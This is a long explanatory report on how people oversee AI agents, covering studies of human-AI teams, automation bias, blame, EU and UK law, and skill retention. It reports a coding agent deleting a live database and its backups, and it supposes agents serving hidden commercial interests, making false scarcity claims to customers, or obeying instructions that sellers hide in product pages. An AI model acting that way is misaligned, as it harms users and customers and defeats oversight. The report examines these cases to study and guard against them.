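On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They scored 0.23 standard deviations lower (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread, and a gap of this size is conventionally considered small. But people with AI did much better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations.

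When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

In one set of experiments, human involvement made results worse on one task and better on another, although the AI alone was 73% accurate on both. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If that is right, an owner who loses her skill at pricing also gets worse at judging the agent's prices, and her corrections may start to do harm.

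The kind of task mattered too. Combining people and AI lowered performance by 0.27 when people chose from fixed options and raised it by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, although this gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems studied, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether this works better.

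These experiments predate current agents, and most used AI that classified or predicted rather than generated content. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, pooled newer experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. Results tended to be better when people and AI did different parts of the work.

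AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for this newer analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the analysis may contain errors they missed. It also gives no separate result for people supervising an agent through a long task.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Singh and colleagues cite a similar study of radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight. But *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* cites a study in which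 access to a model made doctors' diagnoses more accurate.

The evidence closest to the shop owner's case comes from a car-parts retailer. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested the effect of letting merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profits overall, but merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because they knew things the sales data didn't yet show. The shop owner's judgement might likewise be more useful for a new solar lantern than for a kettle she has sold for six years.

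People also override software for worse reasons, such as overload. According to IESE Business School, most managers at the fashion retailer Zara were more likely to depart from recommended prices when they had too many recommendations to check. This is the opposite of approval fatigue, which makes people accept more advice. *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, explains that a bad override can have lasting effects because it changes the demand data from which a pricing algorithm learns.

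### What average accuracy leaves out

Average results are a poor guide to rare disasters. Some of the experiments in the 2024 analysis measured accuracy on sets of 15 to 500 images, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 decisions would probably not have come up.

Suppose the shop owner checks every order and her mistaken corrections cost 20p per order on average. Over 10,000 orders she loses £2,000, so in a typical experiment she would appear better off not checking. But suppose one of those orders is for 2,000 heaters at £31 each that she could neither sell nor return. That order would cost her £62,000, so checking would be worthwhile even if she had only a one-in-thirty chance of stopping it. Reviewing only unusually large orders would give her most of that protection and avoid most of the bad corrections.

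An AI agent that has done well may also do badly when its online environment changes, such as when a supplier redesigns its website. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered the environments of tasks that AI agents had already completed. The agents then failed 49.4% of these tasks on average, and the strongest agent failed 41.7%. The researchers were trying to make the tasks harder, and agents sometimes fail on a second attempt even when nothing has changed, so failures in normal use may be much rarer.

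People can help in such cases if the agent asks them early enough. In a game used in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent trying to make a stone pickaxe succeeded much less often when it worked too long before asking for help, because it could get into situations it couldn't recover from. Human participation was about 10% at the highest level of independence before success fell sharply, so asking earlier didn't require constant supervision.

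### Why supervisors may never learn which is better

An owner can leave each task to whoever does it better only if she knows who that is. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show why she might never find out. In its main example, a machine advises a doctor on whether each patient needs a biopsy.

The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only if she orders the biopsy, a problem called verification bias. She won't order one just to test the machine, because the stakes are high and she wants to do what is best for each patient.

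In the model, a doctor may forever follow the machine on some occasions and overrule it on others, without learning whether it is better than she is. She may also wrongly conclude that it is better. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains that her overruling needn't come from a dislike of machines, because her own decisions limit what she can learn. The model shows that these outcomes are possible, but not how often they happen to real doctors.

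The shop owner faces the same problem when her agent recommends a new camping stove. She finds out how well it sells only if she stocks it. But she has less at stake than the doctor, so she could let the agent decide on a random half of new products, decide on the rest herself, and compare the results.

Larger companies can run such tests more reliably. In *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe two experiments covering over 700,000 products at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. One experiment blocked overrides with poor profit forecasts. This keeps some human judgement without assuming that all of it is good. A shop with a few hundred products would find it much harder to tell good overrides from lucky ones.

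Even if the owner learned that her agent was more accurate, she would still need to know what it was accurate at. Judging a purchase differs from judging whether a hotel review is fake, because a purchase has no single correct answer to measure accuracy against. An agent serving a shadow principal might be very good at predicting the highest price she will accept, and greater accuracy would then make her pay more. Leaving her in charge helps only if she can still tell that the price is high, so some skills are worth keeping even when the agent is better at the job.

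### Who gets the blame?

A person's control may be mainly nominal. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone", which Passi and Singh use for people who take the blame in such cases. The term comes from the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the driver. Here, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and switched them off. A journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators hadn't intervened.

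The plant's designers and managers shared responsibility for the accident with the operators, which weakens the case for keeping people away from the controls. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators relied instead on a reading that was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines blamed human error, which was true of the operators but left out the designers and managers.

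In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's original safety features, which would probably have braked in time, were off in self-driving mode. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the driver. She had been looking down shortly before the crash, so she may deserve some blame, but she hadn't designed a car that depended on her to notice what its software missed.

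Operators don't always get the blame. When a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and the manufacturer faced lawsuits. Elish is also writing about public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. But a person who approves a shopping agent's orders could still be blamed for the agent's mistakes. If the owner approves an order for £31 heaters, the agent's developer can point to her click, even though the approval screen never showed her the £28 offer.

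*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules can make this problem worse. Green reviewed 41 policy documents on government algorithms and found that they relied on people to catch errors that most research suggests they can't reliably catch. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular decision, so his criticism applies more to approving each action than to setting limits.

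In some studies, people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. When judges override risk scores, they often detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. There is also some evidence that human control can help, since staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors.

Green's larger worry is that requiring human review makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. Officials can then adopt it without fixing it and blame the reviewer when it fails. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies that made the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

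Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before they start. He doesn't conclude that governments should simply remove human reviewers, but he accepts that an algorithm may make some decisions mostly or entirely by itself if it has proved trustworthy and the decisions need little individual discretion.

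His criticism therefore supports relying less on individual reviewers and demanding more of the institutions that put them in that role. For shopping agents, those institutions would be developers and marketplaces. A company that presents an approval button as a safeguard should be able to show that its customers catch bad purchases with it. The company can't just assume that the button works, because people in Yan's experiment approved many actions they hadn't asked for.

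### When is it reasonable to remove the person?

Removing a person from a decision is defensible if the agent does better without her, on both ordinary cases and the unusual ones testers can devise. Its worst mistake should be small or reversible, or a hard limit should block it. Someone independent should be able to check whose interests the agent serves, because she will no longer be reviewing its choices. She should be able to do without the skill she loses, or someone else should keep it in practice. Someone with the power to change the system should also answer for its mistakes.

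The shop owner could reasonably let a well-tested agent change kettle prices within a £2 range without asking her. Its mistakes would cost little and she could reverse them the next day, provided she or someone else occasionally compared its prices with other shops'. Letting an agent choose a new supplier of heaters for a care home would be harder to justify, because a bad choice could harm the residents and the agent's record on kettle prices is little evidence of how well it would choose.

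In other cases, a person can't act quickly enough to make a difference. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a coding agent that deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A supervisor watching the screen would have had almost no chance of stopping it. The agent should never have had the power to delete the backups, and the supervisor's slowness doesn't justify letting it run unsupervised with the same powers.

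## What does the law require, and what is proposed?

The law doesn't require the shop owner to stay good at pricing kettles after she hands the job to her agent. Legal duties arise when an AI system affects somebody else, such as a customer, a courier or a job applicant.

The law sets out what companies must do, but there is little evidence yet on whether these duties work for AI agents. Some duties don't apply until 2027 or later, and the one that best fits shopping agents is still a proposal.

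### Letting consumers choose how much to confirm

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed rules for software that buys things on a consumer's behalf. The rules are a small part of its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. As a regulation, the act would apply directly in all 27 member states, without each having to write its own version.

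The proposal covers any "automated system" that can take decisions with legal effects for its user, such as making a contract, without human intervention. The Irish law firm William Fry gives the example of software that reorders household supplies unprompted (*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, 2026). The Czech trade magazine CIOtrends reports that the definition doesn't depend on the one in the EU's AI Act (*Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). Another law firm, Bristows, therefore thinks it could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. A system would be covered even if its user approved every purchase.

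Under Article 26, a company that offers such a system to consumers would have to ask each of them, at first use, which contracts they want to confirm. A shopper could choose to confirm every contract the agent proposes, only contracts that meet criteria she sets, such as a price above €50, or none. The company couldn't make this choice for her, and she could change it at any time. Before asking her to confirm a contract, the agent would have to show her basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

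These options correspond to approving each action, setting limits in advance and leaving the agent alone. The proposal protects the shopper's right to choose a form of control but doesn't assess which one protects her best. She must also choose when she knows least about the agent. The right to change her mind later helps only if she goes back to the settings, and the experience of Claude Code's users suggests that many people who do will choose to confirm less.

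A shopper who doesn't confirm a purchase would still keep her other rights. William Fry points out that, according to the proposal's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), using an agent doesn't waive consumer rights. EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, so a shopper whose agent bought the wrong kettle could generally return it if she noticed the mistake in time.

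### When the agent's provider earns a commission

Article 26 also has a rule about shadow principals. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she had chosen to confirm nothing. According to CIOtrends, Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, sees this duty as a way to stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents".

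If an agent proposed a €31 heater from a seller that pays the agent's provider a commission, it would have to tell the shopper about the commission and wait for her answer. But nothing in Article 26, as William Fry and CIOtrends describe it, would require the agent to show her the same heater for €28 elsewhere, so she would have a reason to be suspicious without seeing the lower price that would confirm it.

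She might also just click "yes", as people in Yan's experiment often did. An agent that earns commission on most of what it buys would constantly ask for her approval, and fatigue from these requests could soon make the disclosure worthless.

The rule may do more good through its effect on providers. William Fry observes that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, whereas one funded by commissions or sponsored placements would have to stop and ask the user each time. A company that wanted to sell a fully autonomous agent would then have a reason to give up commissions, which would remove the conflict of interest rather than just reveal it. That reason is stronger if more people want such an agent, but only a minority in the Okta survey seemed to want that much autonomy.

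The wording leaves some important cases unclear. Bristows asks whether a commission that a seller pays only after a completed sale counts as payment "for proposing" a contract. If it doesn't, providers could avoid that part of the rule by changing when they get paid, although the part about conflicts of interest might still apply.

It is also unclear what happens when a retailer's assistant proposes the retailer's own goods. Because the retailer has an interest in the sale, William Fry thinks the assistant might never be allowed to buy from the retailer's catalogue without asking the customer. That restriction would be excessive for someone who has asked a shop's assistant to reorder the same coffee every month and knows who is selling it. It makes more sense for a marketplace whose assistant could steer customers towards the marketplace's own brands.

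Article 34 would let courts and authorities order a company to disclose evidence of how it designed and operates an online practice, subject to protection for trade secrets. A regulator could use this evidence to find out whether commissions affect an agent's choices in ways a shopper can't see.

### What the proposal leaves out

Article 26 excludes financial services, so an agent that bought insurance or shares for a consumer wouldn't have to offer her the choice about confirmation under this law, though other financial rules might restrict it. The exclusion matters because financial mistakes can be expensive and hard to reverse. For example, she may not be able to undo a sale of shares after the price has moved. According to CIOtrends, it is also unclear how the proposal relates to EU rules on authorising payments.

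Article 27 would relax some duties when both sides use automation, as when a consumer's buying agent deals with a shop's selling agent. The shop could provide the legally required information in a machine-readable format and omit the button warning the consumer that her order obliges her to pay. She would receive a confirmation she can read afterwards. Omitting the button is sensible, since the warning serves no purpose when software places the order, but the consumer could then first review the deal only after the contract is made, unless she has asked to confirm it.

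The proposal doesn't settle who pays if an agent misreads its instructions and orders 40 heaters instead of four. Article 2 leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so the answer could differ between Ireland and Spain. Under Article 36, a company held liable for an unfair practice could recover money from business partners who contributed to it, including software suppliers.

Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. William Fry notes that it doesn't mention sellers who manipulate the agent instead, for example by hiding instructions in a product page. More general rules might apply, depending on whether a court treats the agent's decision as the consumer's own.

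Sellers couldn't require consumers to use an agent, but they could still refuse to deal with one, which was the issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. A shopper might therefore have the right to choose how her agent confirms purchases but find no shop willing to deal with the agent.

Most adults would also gain no protection from a selling agent that works out the most they would pay. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling only if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the buyer is a minor or vulnerable. Sellers wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out whether a buyer is either.

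The act covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, which is its biggest gap for the shop owner. She is a business when she buys 400 heaters to resell, so Article 26 would not require her agent's developer to tell her if it took a commission on the order. Yet she stands to lose far more than someone buying a single heater.

### How far the proposal has got

A breach of these rules would count as an unfair practice without proof that it distorted a consumer's decision. In cases that affect at least two-thirds of member states and two-thirds of the EU's population, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Companies with fewer than 250 employees and turnover below €50 million would have to follow the rules but would be exempt from direct enforcement by the Commission, according to *The Digital Fairness Act*, a guide by the British technology trade association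 techUK.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to develop their own positions and agree on a text. In early December 2026, techUK expected many months of negotiation. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force. Shortly before the proposal appeared, the law firm CMS Wistrand didn't expect the act to be in force before the end of 2028 (*Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). If that is right, millions of people could get used to shopping agents before anyone has to ask them how much they want to confirm.

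### The UK relies on existing law

In late 2026 Britain's competition, financial, data-protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement on AI agents, followed by a longer report on AI and consumers. According to Lewis Silkin's summary of both, the regulators welcome agents that act for users but warn that they may "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones", such as fraud and misleading recommendations.

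The regulators say that existing consumer, data-protection and online-safety law already applies, and that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". They created no new duties, but they want businesses to consider how customers give an agent permission, learn about any commercial interests behind its recommendations, and get mistakes corrected.

The shop owner is therefore responsible for what her agent tells customers. Suppose it learns that heaters sell faster when the product page says only two are left, and starts saying so when there are sixty in the stockroom. She may not know about the claim, but her shop has still misled the customer. techUK reports that the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. A small shop is unlikely to be fined anything near the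 maximum for a first mistake, but the owner has a reason to check what her agent writes.

However, legal responsibility doesn't give her the ability to check what the agent does. The law can hold her to account even when she no longer understands what the agent can do and therefore doesn't meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The law could still improve control indirectly if the risk of a fine persuades her to learn.

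The regulators' report found that consumers expect human oversight to have real power to change the outcome. People who responded to the regulators also wanted to approve an agent's actions in advance, set spending limits, have a clear "off" switch and, in some cases, see traceable logs of what the agent did. These are opinions about what would help. The general law gives businesses more freedom than the Commission's proposal to find out which of these measures help, but it leaves shoppers less certain about what their agents must offer.

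### Platform workers

EU law has stricter requirements for human decision-making when software manages people's work. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies that organise paid work through apps or websites, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

Article 10 requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that would harm the worker as much. Software can flag a courier for possibly faking deliveries, but a person has to decide whether to suspend her.

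Platforms must also oversee the effects of decisions that automated systems make or support, and evaluate these effects at least every two years with workers' representatives involved. They must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to do it, including the authority to override the system. Platforms may not dismiss or punish these staff for doing their job. Without that protection, reviewers may learn not to overrule the software, because doing so repeatedly takes time and money from their employer.

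Under Article 11, the courier can ask for an explanation of a decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority to deal with it. The platform must give her written reasons for serious decisions, such as suspending her or refusing to pay her. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give her a precise written answer. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, compensate her.

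The directive doesn't specify how long a human decision should take or what the manager has to look at, so a manager could still approve 200 proposed suspensions in one afternoon without thinking about any of them. Green's criticism of rules that rely on reviewers applies here, but managers also have to write reasons and defend them to the courier, which makes careless approval riskier than if they only had to click a button.

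Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A directive obliges governments to act, and companies get most of their duties from the resulting national laws. The Commission can bring legal proceedings against a country that misses the deadline, but a courier there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private platform. Her practical rights therefore depend on where she works.

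The directive doesn't protect the shop owner if a marketplace closes her account, because she sells goods there and the marketplace doesn't organise her work. If she sells on a marketplace in the EU, another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may help her. It requires online platforms, except the smallest, to have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and forbids them to decide complaints by automated means alone. But this human review comes after the account has closed, which may be too late for a shop that makes most of its money in December.

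California addressed a similar problem in September 2026 with a law on firing decisions made only by AI. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Such rules depend heavily on what counts as a decision made "only" by AI. If a supervisor spends ten seconds on the software's recommendation and agrees with it, someone still has to determine whether she made the decision or just passed it on.

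### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act describes in the most detail what a human overseer should be able to do. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively.

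The table applies Article 14 to a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants. The Act requires each ability as far as it is appropriate and proportionate.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it would mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it judges unusual careers badly and notices when it ranks every career-changer last |
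| Stay aware of automation bias | She remembers that she may be inclined to accept its ranking |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | She can interview someone it ranked 90th |
| Intervene in it or stop it safely | She can halt it before it sends rejections |

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may pose a serious enough risk, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

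These articles address several failures in the trading cases. Knight's staff had neither a clear screen nor clear guidance on when to disconnect the router, and a company with a high-risk system would have to deal with both problems. But the requirement about automation bias is weak. The Act requires that overseers be aware of the bias, which a company can achieve with an hour's training, but overseers who know about it can still give in to it when tired. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch.

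The Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Two people who trust the same software may make the same mistake, so the rule works best if each checks the match independently.

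These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and the Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July. Duties for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, start on 2 August 2028.

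### Are shopping, pricing and trading agents high-risk?

The list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't include shopping, setting retail prices or trading shares. An ordinary agent that does these things doesn't fall under the human oversight rules in Articles 14 and 26, however much autonomy it has, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for.

The same agent could become high-risk if its owner gave it another job. The list of high-risk uses would cover a shop in the EU using its agent to allocate shifts to shop assistants based on their behaviour, or to assess their performance. It would also cover judging whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay for a heater in instalments. Setting the price of life or health insurance for individuals is listed too, so some pricing software does count. A provider can argue that a listed use poses no significant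 risk, for instance because the system only does a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

A consumer who uses a shopping agent at home wouldn't have a deployer's duties in any case, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. The exemption is reasonable, because appointing a trained overseer would be excessive for everyday shopping.

It is reasonable to leave most commercial agents out of the high-risk rules, because those rules aim to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and overpaying £3 for a kettle threatens none of them. But small losses across millions of purchases can add up to a large one, and the Act's categories aren't designed to cover that. Trading software can also do serious damage, but it is subject to separate rules on limits and monitoring, which regulators developed after earlier failures.

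### What counts as real human involvement?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, long before AI shopping agents appeared. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

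A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Companies could easily get round Article 22 if any human involvement were enough. Guidelines that the EU's data-protection regulators revised in 2018 therefore say that oversight must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's result without influencing it doesn't count as oversight.

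In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to platform work, in the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that in some cases their involvement was little more than symbolic, and it treated those decisions as automated.

Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. A company therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having its software produce a score that a person at another company acts on.

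These cases come closer than the other rules to providing a check on what the person actually did, but the check comes afterwards and usually only if someone complains. A driver who loses her account has a strong reason to bring a case, while a shopper who overpaid by €3 has almost none.

Article 22 fits shopping agents awkwardly. A purchase creates a contract and so has legal effects for the shopper, and an agent that buys without asking has arguably made an automated decision about her. But she told it to buy something and may well have given explicit consent, in which case the provider would probably have to do no more than let her reach a human who could review the decision. The article is more useful against a seller's system that refuses to deal with her or charges her a price so high that she can't buy.

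Article 22 of the GDPR could help a sole trader if software closes her marketplace account, since losing it may cost her most of her income. The shop owner is in the UK, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22. Under the new version, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Companies may make more such decisions than before if they offer safeguards, but tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The EU may also loosen its version. *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (Privacy Laws & Business) mentions a separate Commission proposal to amend the GDPR.

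### Presence, power to intervene and skill

These laws differ most in whether they require a person to take part in a decision or only to be able to change it.

| | Must a person take part? | Must a person be able to intervene? | What must that person know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 (proposed) | If the consumer chooses to confirm, or the provider has a conflict of interest | The consumer can change the settings at any time | Nothing in particular |
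| Platform Work Directive | Yes, for suspensions, dismissals and similar decisions | Yes, overseers must be able to override the system | What is necessary to oversee it |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually not for each decision | Yes, including by stopping the system | What is necessary to oversee it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes for significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Yes, when the company relies on a contract or consent | Enough to change the decision, according to regulators |

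None of these rules expressly requires anyone to keep the skill to do the work without the system. A company could comply with the AI Act even if its recruiters had forgotten how to choose candidates without a ranking, provided they could still oversee the software competently. The EU's trading rules go a little further by requiring firms to employ enough technically skilled staff, but they do not require firms to keep those staff in practice.

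A court or regulator could interpret "necessary competence" more strictly, so that Article 26 of the AI Act would require retraining when skills fade. An overseer who can no longer judge an applicant herself can hardly decide when to override a ranking, so an employer that lets her lose that ability may no longer be able to claim that it assigned oversight to a competent person. This interpretation is plausible because the duty continues for as long as the employer uses the system.

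The argument has limits, because an overseer may still spot mistakes without all the skill she once had. The Act also sets no test that would reveal a decline in skill. An employer could rely on a certificate issued in 2028 until 2033, and probably nobody would ask whether it was still true unless something went wrong.

Consumers have the least protection against losing skill, and the law is probably right not to do more, since few shoppers would accept a duty to practise comparing heaters. But the proposed rules rely on the shopper to judge and confirm an offer when her agent discloses a conflict of interest. The less she knows about prices, the less her confirmation protects her, and neither the Commission's proposal nor the UK regulators' statement requires the agent to give her a second price for comparison.

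## Which measures could preserve skill and control?

No law requires the shop owner to stay good at pricing heaters, so she would have to arrange practice herself. Employers could arrange it for their staff, and an agent's developer could build some of it into the product. Researchers and regulators have proposed many ways to protect people's skill and attention, but few have tested them with agents, and hardly anyone has tested them with people who buy or sell through agents. Most of the evidence comes from short online experiments and aviation.

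### Keeping a skill in use

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying task without it. This would keep individuals in practice and ensure that someone in the organisation still understands the work well enough to check it. They didn't test the idea.

Working without the agent is expensive when the agent would have done better, but the owner can avoid most of that cost by practising in parallel. Every Sunday she could pick ten products, write down the price she would charge for each, and only then look at the agent's price, because people who have already seen an AI's answer are more likely to agree with it. The agent's prices would stay in force, so she would lose no sales, and at a minute per product the practice would take under nine hours a year.

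However, she wouldn't learn whether her own prices would have done better, and feedback may be part of why the customer-support workers learned from their AI assistant. She could get some feedback by letting two of her ten prices, chosen at random, take effect for a week.

Simulation lets people practise for rare emergencies. The owner's assistant could show her last year's stock levels and sales only up to 1 November and have her place the Christmas orders. They could then compare her orders with what customers bought. This works better for ordering than for pricing, because the records can't show what would have sold at prices she didn't charge.

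The assistant has no pricing skill to maintain, so he needs a different arrangement. In staged access, he would price by hand at first, later set his own price before seeing the agent's, and finally approve the agent's prices. The evidence for this is indirect. Pupils whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm seen with the open chatbot, but that experiment didn't test a gradual move from one to the other. The owner should test the assistant without the agent to decide when he is ready to move on, since the Norwegian trainees' better results with AI didn't last once it was removed. Staged access makes the assistant slower for the first few months, and he may take what he learns to another shop.

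### What aviation tried

Aviation regulators have dealt with unused skills for much longer. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that pilots turn off the autopilot more often when their workload is low, according to NBAA (2013), a business-aviation association. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically. The captain would decide each time whether to do so, considering weather, traffic and tiredness. The FAA also advised against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported them.

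The FAA repeated this advice in *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular without the force of law. US rules do require airline pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in training, such as recovering from a stall or making an instrument approach with a simulated engine failure. But airlines and captains largely decide how much pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

Even compulsory exercises may miss a loss of skill. The FAA warns that pilots know many of them so well that the results may not show how well they would fly in other situations. It recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without the usual automatic guidance. It also notes that accident and incident reports link errors in manual flying during unusual events to weak thinking skills, which fits Casner and colleagues' simulator findings.

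Nobody seems to have measured whether the 2017 guidance made pilots more skilled. The FAA drew up a questionnaire, the *SAFO Survey for Training*, to ask airlines what they had done in response, but the answers would show only whether airlines had adopted the guidance.

RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so it is unclear whether the guidance increased hand flying.

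The advisory also describes an experiment in which 126 airline pilots flew an approach in a simulator without the usual guidance. Pilots of short-haul aircraft, who take off and land more often, were more accurate than pilots of long-haul aircraft. This supports the link between practice and skill, though the two groups also flew different types of aircraft. Another study found that after a break, pilots could regain up to 75% of their proficiency in as little as five minutes of practice. Short refreshers may be enough for some flying skills, but it's less clear that they would be enough for setting prices.

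Airlines can also discourage practice without meaning to. Many record flight data automatically, and RASG-PA warns that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear being punished for small deviations. It recommends that airlines accept more variation while pilots are practising. A retailer that wanted its buyers to set some prices themselves would likewise have to leave those prices out of the buyers' sales targets.

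Regulation suits aviation well because airlines have access to simulators and a pilot's mistake can kill hundreds of people. Making a kettle seller pass a pricing test would be hard to justify, but the case for testing is stronger for a trading firm, whose mistakes can move a whole market.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Writing down an answer first might also help people catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt people who would otherwise accept a suggestion automatically. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in an online experiment and analysed the results of 199 people.

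Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to see it.

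The table covers the questions on which the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

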